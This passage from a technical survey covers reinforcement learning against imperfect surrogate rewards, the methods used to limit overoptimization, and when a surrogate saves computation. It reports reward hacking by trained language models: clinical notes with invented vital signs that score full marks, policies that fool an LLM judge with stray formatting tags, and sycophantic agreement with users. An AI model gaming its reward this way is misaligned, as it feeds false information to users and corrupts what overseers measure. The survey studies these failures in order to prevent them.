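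Liu and colleagues found the opposite, that reasoning surrogates did better than immediate ones. The two studies differ in many ways, but in both, the better surrogate worked more like its true evaluator. The evaluator reasoned before scoring in Liu and colleagues' study and answered immediately in Raychev and colleagues' study. Part of each advantage may therefore come from biases that the surrogate and evaluator share. In a test by Raychev and colleagues, a different judge chose the stories from the immediate surrogates in only 42 of 80 comparisons. Highly rated writing was also not always varied. In one setting, 94 percent of the best policy's stories began with the same line.

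Optimizing an imperfect reward doesn't always lead to overoptimization. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments and imperfect rewards. In 19.3 percent of the tests, the true return rose and then fell as optimization increased. The imperfect rewards were mixtures of the true reward and an unrelated random one, so the percentage may not apply to learned surrogates.

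They explain this geometrically. A policy's return depends on how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this space. At first, moving in the surrogate's direction usually raises the true return as well. Once the policy reaches the solid's boundary, it can only keep raising the surrogate return by moving along a face, and on some faces this lowers the true return.

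### Errors that do no harm

A constant error does not change the best policy when all episodes are equally long, so the regret bound only needs to account for how much the errors vary. If the surrogate's errors all lie between 0.9 and 1.1, subtracting 1 from each leaves a maximum absolute error of 0.1, so the bound holds with ε = 0.1.

For a single decision, the surrogate only has to rank the best action first. If the best action's true reward exceeds the next best by a margin g, errors smaller than g/2 cannot change the choice. In the invented layer-splitting example, moving to layer 8 had a true reward of −9.5 and staying at layer 6 had −10.6, so errors smaller than 0.55 would not have changed the decision. Underrating a bad configuration by any amount is also harmless, since no good policy would choose it.

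When an episode has several steps, a surrogate must keep the policies' total returns in order, and ranking individual rewards correctly isn't enough to ensure this. Suppose one policy earns 3 and then 3, and another earns 5 and then 0. The first is better, by 6 to 5. A surrogate that predicts the square of each reward keeps the individual rewards in order, but its totals are 18 and 25, so the agent learns the second policy. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the true and surrogate rewards put policies in the same order exactly when the angle between the two reward directions is zero, after removing differences that no policy can affect.

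### Errors that help

Some errors even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. The policy computes a raw score for each possible output and converts these scores into probabilities. In the simplest case, training changes an output's raw score at the rate

(probability of the output) × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

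Because of the first factor, the score of a likely but mediocre output can rise much faster than that of an unlikely but excellent one. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30 percent, and all other outputs have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The best output's score then rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44, or 0.014, while the mediocre output's score rises at 0.3 × 1.24, or 0.37, about 26 times faster. The policy soon produces the mediocre output almost every time, and the best one becomes so rare that training hardly affects it.

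If the surrogate wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, that output's score falls slightly while the best output's score rises at a rate of 0.02, faster than before. The policy moves directly to the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. In their simulations with the same rewards, the delay grows as the best output becomes rarer.

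They sort errors by their effect on training:

| Output | Its surrogate reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Higher than the best output's | Harmful: the policy may learn the bad output |
| Bad, but likelier than the best | Above average, but below the best output's | Harmful: learning slows down |
| Any except the best | Wrong, but below the starting average | Usually harmless |
| Very unlikely at the start | Wrong in any way | Harmless for a limited time |
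| Mediocre, but likelier than the best | Too low | Can be helpful |

A surrogate error that preserves the ranking of all policies leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can still slow learning.

The fourth row is compatible with the result of Fluri and colleagues, whose harmful surrogates overrate exactly such rare outputs, because the two results assume different lengths of training. Fluri and colleagues assume a policy fully optimized for the surrogate. In the theorem of Shang and colleagues, the probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so a flaw that is harmless in a short run may dominate a long one.

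The theory assumes a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a language model. To test it on language models, Shang and colleagues trained four of them with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model as the true evaluator. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore a wrong ranking when the worse responses all scored below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The categories therefore explain only a small part of the difference between good and bad reward models.

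In a second experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only if the response followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the half points could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward let it learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. These results don't justify deliberately adding errors to a surrogate, because in some cases only the half points worked, and because a designer would need the true evaluator to know which outputs are mediocre.

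### Which cases are safe and which are risky

The risk from a given average error depends on how many inputs the policy can produce, how far they are from the evaluation records, and how hard training searches among them:

| Case | Possible inputs | Distance from the records | Strength of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer splitting | At most 32 splits, under varying radio conditions | Small if the radio conditions are similar | Weak: a few nearby splits at each step |
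| PPF | Three formulas and a scaling factor at each pruning ratio | Small: the agent stays within a measured grid | Weak: at most 750 predictions in training |
| Choosing from known prompts | A fixed list for each question | Small for similar questions | Weak: one choice from the list |
| Training a policy to write text | Practically unlimited | Grows during training | Strong: often over a million scored responses |

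In layer splitting, an agent that starts at layer 6 and moves one layer at a time can reach 11 splits within five steps. Suppose these splits were all equally good and the surrogate's errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.074, the square root of the reported mean squared error. The split with the best predicted score would then be overrated by only about 0.12 on average. Neighboring splits probably have similar errors, which would make the overrating smaller still.

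Even with a small set of choices, the surrogate can fail if conditions change. The records for layer splitting came from links that lost up to 30 percent of their packets, so the surrogate could be badly wrong about every split on a link that loses half of them. A surrogate for open text, on the other hand, can be safe if the search is weak. In the example with the flawed surrogate, choosing the best of 10 responses ran into the flaw only 1 percent of the time.

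When there are few possible inputs, the designer can also estimate the largest error directly. An engineer who has already tested a layer-splitting surrogate on every reachable split can use the largest difference between measurement and prediction as an estimate of ε, which makes the regret bound useful. This is impossible for open text, because the response with the largest error may be one that no policy has written yet.

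## What stops the policy from exploiting the surrogate's errors?

In the layer-removal example, one wrong prediction taught the agent to remove all three layers. Measuring that choice would have exposed the error. The most direct remedy is to repeatedly measure what the current policy chooses, add the results to the evaluation records and refit the surrogate.

### Refitting on the policy's own choices

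```
records = true results for a broad sample of inputs
policy  = starting policy
best    = starting policy

repeat:
    surrogate = fit(records)
    policy    = train(policy, surrogate)
    choices   = sample of inputs the policy now produces
    results   = true_evaluator(choices)
    if results beat the best so far:
        best = policy
    if surrogate(choices) is close to results:
        stop
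    records = records + (choices, results)

return best
```

Each new measurement first tests the surrogate and then becomes training data. In the layer example, the loop needs only two rounds. The first policy removes three layers, training on the new measurement corrects the surrogate, and the second policy removes only two.

Iterated RLHF applies the same loop to text by collecting fresh human comparisons of the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) calls this the usual defense against a policy exploiting the surrogate's errors, but points out that every round requires new labels and another training run.

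Refitting can also be slow to find errors, because the policy concentrates on whichever error the surrogate rewards most. In one simulation by Dandapanthula and colleagues, the starting policy had a 1 percent chance of producing any of four bad outputs. Each had a true reward of −1, but the surrogate scored them 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. After training at the strength used in the main comparison, the policy would produce the first bad output about 99.7 percent of the time, so nearly all the labels would go to it. Once its score was corrected, the next policy would produce the second about 96 percent of the time, and finding the third and fourth would take further rounds. A single round of up to 64 labels left the regret above 3.4, compared with about 4.0 with no labels.

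Cases where the surrogate underrates a good output are harder to find this way, because the policy avoids those outputs and the loop never measures them. The broad sample at the start is the main protection against this.

### Envelope sampling

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a way to choose the labels so that one round of refitting can find several errors at once. They assume training with a KL penalty of weight 1/β, which reweights each output by exp(β × reward), so a larger β means stronger optimization. Regret here is the loss in true reward minus the same penalty. They prove that

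regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × recalibration error

The recalibration error is the variance of the difference between the true reward and the refitted surrogate, over the distribution from which the designer draws outputs to label. It is a variance because a constant error does no harm. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of how often a policy produces an output to how often the designer would draw that output for labeling. This maximum covers all outputs and all policies trained on the refitted surrogate, the true reward, or any blend of the two.

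Suppose there is one good output with a true reward of 0 and 100 bad ones with a true reward of −1. The starting policy gives a bad output 1 percent of the time, and the surrogate wrongly scores every bad output at +1. On samples from the starting policy, the surrogate's mean squared error is only 0.04. But with β = 5, training on the surrogate's scores raises the share of bad outputs from 1 to 60 percent, for a regret of about 1.0.

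If the labels come from the starting policy, each bad output is 60 times as common in the trained policy as in the labeled sample, so the coverage factor is 60. Giving half the labels to bad outputs lowers the factor to 2 but raises the recalibration error before any correction from 0.04 to 1, so the bound initially falls only from about 5.9 to 5.0. The advantage is that about 250 of 500 labels would then fall on bad outputs. With labels from the starting policy, only about five would, and most of the error would remain.

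The designer doesn't know in advance which outputs are bad. Envelope sampling therefore takes every reward function within a certain distance of the surrogate and, for each output, finds the highest probability that training on any of these functions could give it. These maximum probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, form the envelope. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no other distribution has a lower worst-case coverage factor.

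The envelope has a simple formula. If p is an output's probability after training on the uncorrected surrogate, its weight is

p / ( p + (1 − p)·exp(−βS) )

where S limits how much the surrogate's error can differ between two outputs. A second limit, M, applies to the standard deviation of the error and can replace S with a smaller value for outputs that are not rare. The sampling procedure is:

1. Train a policy on the uncorrected surrogate.
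2. Draw an output from this policy and compute p.
3. Keep the output with a probability proportional to its weight divided by p, which favors unlikely outputs.
4. Repeat until there are enough outputs, then label them with the true evaluator.

With βS = 5, an output with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.99, and the third step keeps about 1.3 percent of its draws. An output with p = 0.001 has a weight of 0.13, and the step keeps 87 percent of its draws. The common output was 500 times as likely as the rare one before this step and is about 8 times as likely after it.

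In the example with 100 bad outputs, finding all of them with 95 percent probability takes about 76,000 labels if outputs are sampled from the starting policy, but at most about 1,500 if they are sampled from the envelope. These numbers assume that a label corrects the surrogate only on the output it belongs to, so a surrogate that can generalize needs far fewer.

When βS is large, the procedure needs many draws for each one it keeps. In the simulation with four unequal errors, it would need about 13 million. The alternative is to train a policy with a bonus for unlikely outputs, but Dandapanthula and colleagues have shown this only in small artificial settings.

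The theory also assumes that the true reward and the refitted surrogate both lie within the chosen distance of the original surrogate, which they say "typically cannot be verified". A designer who already knew how wrong the surrogate could be would have less need for labels. In their experiment with clinical notes, they set S so that the third step would keep about 80 percent of the draws, rather than basing it on a measured limit on the error, so the guarantee may not cover that experiment.

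### Results on clinical notes and sycophancy

In the clinical experiment, the policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and the surrogate, Qwen3-8B, scored how complete each note was. The surrogate gave points for documented vital signs even when the policy had made them up. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a pulse of 72 and other invented values. It still scored 18 out of 18.

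The true evaluator was GPT-5.6 Terra, not a physician. It labeled eight notes, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used them to rewrite the surrogate's scoring instructions. Dandapanthula and colleagues then trained the policy with DPO. The results are averages over three repetitions:

| Policy | Quality, from 0 to 1 | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Original completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
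| Untrained | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| 128 updates, labels on ordinary notes | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| 128 updates, labels on envelope notes | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

The rewritten instructions explain much of the difference. With envelope notes, they gave no points for vital signs if the note contained invented numbers, whereas with ordinary notes they only limited or reduced the score. Envelope sampling prevented damage but didn't clearly improve the notes, since the gain over the untrained policy was 0.007, well within the margin of error.

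Plain refitting, which uses the eight labels on unfiltered notes from the policy trained on the original surrogate, did at least as well as the envelope. Quality after 64 updates was 0.680 with plain refitting and 0.666 with the envelope. Three or more invented vital signs appeared in 1 of 192 notes with plain refitting and in 4 with the envelope. Over the three repetitions, each method picked 24 notes to label, and 17 of them were the same. The clinical results are therefore good evidence for labeling what an optimized policy produces, but not for the envelope's extra step.

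The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Qwen3.8-27B answered 58 trivia questions after the user suggested a wrong answer, and could choose only between that answer and the right one. It was wrong 3.1 percent of the time. The surrogate was the same model with instructions to reward agreement, and optimizing for it raised the error rate to 37.7 percent. Dandapanthula and colleagues computed the optimized policies exactly instead of training them. The table gives the results after 256 draws and the average number of draws needed to label both answers to every question:

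| Source of labels | Error rate after 256 draws | Draws to label every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33.5% | more than 14,000 |
| Policy optimized for the surrogate | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

Filtering did help here, although most of the improvement again came from labeling an optimized policy's outputs. The envelope's advantage was clearest in the simulation with four unequal errors, where it reduced regret to below 0.2 with 64 labels.

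### Ensembles and a penalty for disagreement

An ensemble is a group of surrogates that predict the same result. If they learned from the same records but make different mistakes, disagreement among them is a warning that a prediction may be wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores. The first is the mean, the second is the lowest score, and the third is

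reward = mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

Here are three invented responses with scores from five surrogates, using λ = 0.5:

| Response | True reward | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |
| B | 2.0 | 9.0, 2.0, 2.5, 2.0, 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | −0.30 |
| C | 1.0 | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

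Response B exploits a flaw in one of the five surrogates. The mean ranks B above Response A, but the other two rules do not. Response C exploits a flaw that all five surrogates share, so all three rules rank it first.

Coste and colleagues used a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the true evaluator. Their surrogates differed only in random seed, which changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. In best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 responses, taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement both prevented overoptimization, even with a quarter of the training labels reversed. Averaging the scores still allowed overoptimization with those noisy labels. Compared with a single surrogate, ensembles raised the final true reward by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy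 ones.

With PPO, using the surrogates' lowest score or penalizing their disagreement reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of true reward. A single surrogate needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for errors like the one in response C. They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each copy. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate. But two reward models from different copies disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Reward models from the same copy agreed more often, so comparing them was less likely to reveal errors.

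Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models worked better when the members were built from separately pretrained models than when they were all built from the same one, and that both kinds beat single reward models. Neither kind stopped the policy from exploiting errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too short when the policy was rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when it was rewarded for general quality, and a chat assistant overused formulaic answers. Coste and colleagues found ensembles more effective, which may be partly because they used labels from a reward model, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for most of their tasks.

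More members help little if their errors are similar. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error as

σ² · ( 1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J )

where J is the number of surrogates, σ² is the variance of each one's error and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.5, five surrogates reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and a hundred reduce it only to 0.505σ². Five correlated surrogates are then worth about 1.7 independent ones.

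Afrin and Shihab also prove that it is impossible to detect an error shared by all the surrogates from their scores alone. If every surrogate overrates response C by 3 points, the scores are the same as they would be if C were 3 points better. Distinguishing the two cases requires the true evaluator or other outside evidence.

The members' scores also have to be comparable, but Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. If one member's scores all run 5 points below the others', it will nearly always give the lowest score, and an ensemble that takes the minimum will behave like that one surrogate. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

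For layer splitting, five small networks would take very little computation to run. For text, running five reward models takes about five times the computation of running one, and training the underlying language models separately takes much more. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes earlier designs that need less computation, in which the reward models share most of one network and differ only in their output layers or in small sets of added weights. It reports that added weights worked better than separate output layers. But reward models that share a network are also likely to share its errors.

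### KL penalties and early stopping

A designer can also limit how hard the policy optimizes the surrogate, for example with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the weight of this penalty and found that it made training settle closer to the initial policy, but the penalized policy earned the same true reward as an unpenalized one at the same distance from the initial policy. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, although they warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

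Early stopping needs no penalty. The designer saves the policy at intervals, measures each version with the true evaluator and keeps the best. The measurements are the only extra work, but the method cannot produce a better policy than any reached during training.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning suggests that stopping too late is worse than stopping too early. The true gain is x·(1 − log x) times the peak gain, where x is the square root of the ratio of the KL divergence to its optimal value, the one at which the true gain peaks. Stopping at a quarter of the optimal KL divergence (x = 0.5) keeps 85 percent of the peak gain. Continuing to four times the optimum (x = 2) keeps 61 percent, and continuing to 7.4 times keeps none.

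Later evidence is more favorable to KL penalties. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared them with no penalty and with a newer method, gradient regularization. They trained Qwen2.5 models with three kinds of reward. In the first three rows, the results are win rates against reference responses. The others are accuracies on GSM8K:

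| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| LLM judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| LLM judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rules, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
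| Fixed rules, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty helped in every test with a reward model or LLM judge. When fixed rules checked the answer and its format instead, the penalty made no real difference for the larger policy and hurt the smaller one. This makes sense, because the rules had much less error to exploit and the penalty still limited what the policy could learn.

Most of this is compatible with the earlier finding. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal distances from the starting policy, and a penalty can improve the final policy just by keeping it from moving too far. This probably explains the result with the larger policy and the LLM judge, where training without a penalty lowered accuracy from 37.5 to 1.9 percent. It explains the reward-model tests less convincingly. Ackermann and colleagues already stopped those runs early according to their win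 rates, so the penalty seems to have done more there than limit how far the policy moved.

The KL penalty's reference point can matter as well as the policy's distance from it. In a related experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and periodically reset the reference point to the current policy. For a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, this raised the win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, and no weight for the ordinary penalty did as well. The resets made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which won about 82 percent of comparisons with or without them.

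### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization aims to keep the policy away from narrow peaks in the surrogate reward, where a small change in the policy causes a large change in the score. Ackermann and colleagues argue that such peaks are often errors, since the true reward is less likely to change so abruptly. The policy maximizes

surrogate return − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The gradient measures how steeply the surrogate return rises as the policy's weights change. Here γ is the strength of the penalty, not the discount factor. Suppose one path raises the return by 1 over a distance of 1, and another raises it by 1 over a distance of 0.1. Their slopes are 1 and 10, so with γ = 0.01 the penalty, which is γ times the squared slope, is 0.01 on the first path and 1 on the second. Halfway up the second path, the policy has gained 0.5 in reward but incurs a penalty of 1, which discourages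 it from continuing.

Computing the penalty's effect exactly would take a lot of computation. Ackermann and colleagues instead compute the gradient, move the weights slightly along it, and compute the gradient again with the same responses. They use the difference between the two gradients to adjust the update. In one experiment, this increased the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but the whole step took only about 1 percent longer because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The method also needs a good value for γ, which they found by searching over several settings.

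Gradient regularization had the best result in every row of the table. Its advantage was largest with the LLM judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The judge could see the correct answer, but policies trained without a penalty learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient norm increased as this began. In the reward-model tests, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts, so those results do not show whether people would prefer the responses.

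Gradient regularization does not protect against an error that covers a wide area. If a reward model gives slightly more reward for every extra sentence, for example, the reward has no narrow peak, and the policy can follow a gentle slope toward very long answers. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this in their experiments, but they warn that gradient regularization could even steer a policy toward such errors. Their mathematical argument also assumes continuous actions, but a language model chooses among separate tokens.

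### Using the surrogate only while it predicts well

The designer can also decide from round to round whether to trust the surrogate. After each round, the true evaluator measures a sample of the policy's choices. If the surrogate's predictions match these measurements well enough, the next round uses the surrogate. Otherwise, training uses true rewards until there are enough new records to refit the surrogate.

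When measurements arrive in batches, the policy can train further on a surrogate between them, and each new batch is a natural time to check the surrogate. *Model-based reinforcement learning for biological sequence design* (Dohan, Colwell and colleagues) uses PPO to design DNA and protein sequences. Testing the sequences takes laboratory work, so there are only a few rounds, each with a large batch of candidates.

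A pass-or-fail rule needs a large test sample. If the correlation between predictions and results is 0.5 in a sample of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the surrogate might be nearly useless or quite good. Passing the test shows only that the surrogate worked for the previous policy, so the next round should be short enough that the policy cannot change much before another check.

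A finer rule makes the decision separately for each input. In *Improved Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design*, Kim et al. start from measured sequences with high scores, hide a random share of each one, and let the policy fill in the gaps. They hide less where the surrogate is less certain. If they hide 5 percent of a 100-unit sequence, the new sequence differs from the original in about five places at most. The method did better than existing ones on DNA, RNA, protein and peptide tasks.

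Another option is to send uncertain inputs to the true evaluator during training, but evaluating even a small share of inputs this way can take up most of the training time. If the layer-splitting agent measured 5 percent of its 24,000 steps, the 1,200 measurements would take about 30 hours, whereas the run that used only the surrogate took 7.7 minutes.

If the uncertainty estimate comes from disagreement within an ensemble, it will miss errors that all the members share. Some measurements should therefore be made on responses chosen at random from the policy's output, whether or not the surrogate is certain about them. If 1 percent of the policy's responses exploit a flaw, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those responses.

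## Does the surrogate save computation once its training data is counted?

A surrogate saves computation only if it replaces more true evaluations than its training data required. In layer splitting, the training run took 7.7 minutes with the surrogate, but Chen and colleagues first had to run the language model 9,718 times to collect the evaluation records.

### The break-even formula

Let c be the time for one true evaluation and s the time for one prediction. A designer collects n records, spends time F fitting the surrogate, and then does k training runs with N rewards each. After each run, v true evaluations check the finished policy. The surrogate saves time if

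n·c + F + k·(N·s + v·c) < k·N·c

The left side is the total time with the surrogate, and the right side is the total time with measured rewards. For a small network, F and s are close to zero, so the surrogate breaks even after about n/(N − v) runs. The speedup over k runs is about k·N/(n + k·v). Records held out for testing count toward n because they take as long to measure as training records.

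Chen and colleagues do not report how long the 9,718 layer-splitting records took to collect, but the time can be estimated by assuming that measuring a record takes as long as a training step with measured perplexity. Training that way takes more than 24 days for 24,000 steps, or at least 86 seconds per step, so the records would have taken about 9.7 days. With that time included, the first run was about 2.5 times faster than training with measured perplexity, not the 4,500 times suggested by the 7.7 minutes alone.

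Later runs get nearly the full saving, but only if the designer skips the checks. The table adds 200 true evaluations after each run, enough for the comparison with a fixed split described earlier:

| Training runs | With measured perplexity | With the surrogate | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 days | 9.9 days | 2.4 |
| 10 | 240 days | 11.8 days | 20 |
| 100 | 2,400 days | 30 days | 79 |

With these checks, the speedup can never exceed about 117, however many runs share the surrogate.

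Chen and colleagues reused the problem many times. They compared three algorithms over three ranges of radio conditions, three limits on how far the agent can move the split, and several values of four PPO settings. These comparisons required about 20 training runs, which would have taken more than a year on one machine with measured perplexity but take less than three hours with the surrogate once the records exist. In one comparison, agents allowed to move the split by two or three layers at a time learned more slowly but ended with higher rewards.

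In the pseudocode, PPO starts with measured rewards and switches to the surrogate later, but this order would not change the total time much. If the first 9,718 steps supplied the records, they would still take 9.7 days, and the remaining steps would take less than five minutes. To make the first run much faster, an engineer would have to use fewer records. If 1,000 were enough, the first run would be about 20 times faster, including the checks. The engineer can find out how many are enough by fitting the surrogate after every few hundred records and stopping when its test error levels off.

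### PPF and other cases

PPF saves computation only if its surrogate is reused across training runs. Ma and colleagues collected 775 records to train the surrogate, slightly more than the 750 rewards needed for one run of 150 episodes with five ratios each. They trained separate agents for pruning ratios of 20, 40 and 50 percent and another for the range from 20 to 40 percent. If all four runs were equally long, the 775 records replaced 3,000 evaluations, an almost fourfold reduction for each language model.

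The saving in hours is less certain. The paper's abstract gives 98 seconds for one evaluation, but its results section gives about 100 seconds for a whole episode of five evaluations. Collecting the records took about 21 hours if the first figure is right and about four if the second is. Either way, training with measured rewards would have taken almost the same time as collecting the records.

For a single pruning ratio, an engineer could skip both the surrogate and the agent by measuring all 31 masks in the grid, which would take at most 51 minutes. PPF's records already include those measurements for 25 ratios. An agent can choose a scaling factor between two measured ones, but this would probably improve the result only slightly.

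The same calculation works for two cases from earlier sections:

| Case | True evaluations for the records | True evaluations saved per run | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small judges replacing gpt-oss-120b | 164,000 | about 1.2 million | 0.14 |
| Layer splitting | 9,718 | 23,800 | 0.41 |
| PPF | 775 | 750 | 1.03 |
| Call center | 200 | about 75 | 2.7 |

For the call center, one true evaluation is one simulated run. Ghasemloo and colleagues used the same surrogate to train agents for two different rewards. This saved about 150 runs, but generating the surrogate's training data took 200. For the judges, the table makes the surrogate look better than it is, because running a small judge also takes computation.

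### Exhaustive search and caching

Layer splitting has only 32 possible splits. Once the surrogate is trained, a program can predict the perplexity of every split under the current radio conditions, add the load term and pick the split with the lowest total. This always finds the best split according to the surrogate, whereas PPO may choose a worse one, and changing the weight λ no longer requires a new policy. Reinforcement learning would be worthwhile if changing the split carried its own penalty, such as the time to load more layers onto the phone, because the best choice would then depend on how the radio link was likely to change.

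The policy PPO learned looks simple enough to write down as a rule. Chen and colleagues plotted 500 of the trained agent's decisions, and the split tended to move deeper into the model as noise increased.

Another option is to cache each true result and reuse it when the same input comes up again. The noise and fading values are continuous, so exact repeats are rare, but an engineer could round each value to one of 10 levels. An agent that can reach 15 splits would then have 1,500 possible inputs, each occurring 16 times on average over the 24,000 steps. Measuring each input once would take at most a day and a half and require no surrogate.

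A cache treats all conditions within a cell as identical, whereas a surrogate can interpolate between them. A cache also repeats any random error in a stored measurement each time the agent revisits that cell, so noisy inputs need several measurements each. Even with five measurements per input, filling the cache would take about 7.5 days, less time than the original records took. Caching does not help when inputs rarely repeat, as with a policy that writes text.

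### Keeping the language model in the loop

Some recent systems reduce the computation needed to train with measured rewards by taking fewer or shorter measurements. *RAMP* (Gautam and Jha, 2026) trains an agent to choose how many bits to use for each of the 224 weight matrices in LLaMA2-7B. The system measures perplexity once per episode, after the agent has made all 224 choices, and training takes at most 250 episodes. A surrogate would therefore have to learn from fewer than 250 measurements to save computation. AMQ, the surrogate-guided search described earlier, measured 10,250 combinations for the same number of matrices.

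The choice of learning algorithm greatly affected how much computation training needed. Gautam and Jha used soft actor-critic (SAC), which took 6 GPU-hours and reached a perplexity of 5.54, compared with 48 GPU-hours and 5.62 for PPO. SAC stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, and it also rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. It already contains networks that estimate the return of each choice from past measurements, so it gets some of the benefit of a surrogate without a separate one.

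The 6 hours probably do not include a full perplexity test in every episode. They average less than two minutes for each of the 200 episodes, but Gautam and Jha say the full WikiText-2 test takes three to five minutes.

RAMP's policy can also be reused on other language models, because the 11 numbers the agent receives for each matrix, such as its depth, its size and the spread of its weights, have the same meaning there. Without further training, the policy from LLaMA2-7B gave LLaMA2-13B a perplexity of 4.95, compared with 4.96 for a policy trained on LLaMA2-13B itself. On Mistral-7B the figures were 5.56 and 5.58. These differences are too small to show that transfer is better, but it saved a training run each time. Most surrogates in the earlier sections would have needed new records for each new model.

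In WINDQuant, Nguyen and colleagues shorten the measurement by using 64 short texts, which contain about 16,000 tokens in total, compared with about 245,000 in the WikiText-2 test. Over seven checkpoints of one training run, the short test had a correlation of 0.997 with WikiText-2 perplexity. Four of those checkpoints had almost the same perplexity, so the correlation depends mostly on the other three.

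Training for an eight-billion-parameter model still took 49 hours on one GPU, or about half an hour for each of 100 episodes. A forward pass over 16,000 tokens takes seconds, so most of that time must go to quantizing the model, which involves fitting a scale for each of its thousands of pieces. A surrogate would save time here only if it predicted perplexity from the chosen bits alone, so the system could skip quantization too.

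A simple rule performed nearly as well as the trained agent. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the pieces of a one-billion-parameter model by the size of their weights and activations, and gave more bits to the highest-ranked pieces. The rule reached a perplexity of 8.88 on the short test at 2.18 bits per weight, compared with 8.76 at 2.07 bits for the agent.

In FastForward Pruning, the agent of Yuan and colleagues scores all the layers in one step, and a fixed procedure turns the scores into pruning ratios that meet the target. The number of test texts per measurement rises along an S-shaped curve:

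texts at step t = maximum × [ a + (1 − a) / (1 + exp(−0.01·(t − 500))) ]

where a is the share used at the start. The printed formula has t and 500 reversed, which would make the number of texts fall during training, contrary to the description. If training lasted 1,000 steps and began with a tenth of the texts, the average measurement would use about 55 percent of them. The target pruning ratio rises along the same curve, because random choices at a high ratio often destroy the model and produce an infinite perplexity, which teaches the agent nothing.

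An evolutionary search for 20 percent pruning of LLaMA-7B took 23.6 GPU-hours, almost four times as long as FastForward Pruning's 6.13. It also ended with a higher perplexity (6.89 against 6.64). According to the paper's text, the search for 30 percent pruning took 0.9 GPU-hours more when it started from FastForward Pruning's trained policy. A note to the results table describes the full 7.03 hours as additional, but the text is probably right, because 0.9 is the difference between 7.03 and 6.13.

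Here too, a fast rule is competitive with search. FLAP, which needs no search, reached a perplexity of 6.90 in about a minute. Part of the searched method's advantage over FLAP came from adjusting the remaining weights after pruning. On LLaMA2-7B, pruning every layer equally and then making this adjustment gave a perplexity of 7.15, and the searched ratios lowered it to 6.79.

### Solving a simple surrogate exactly

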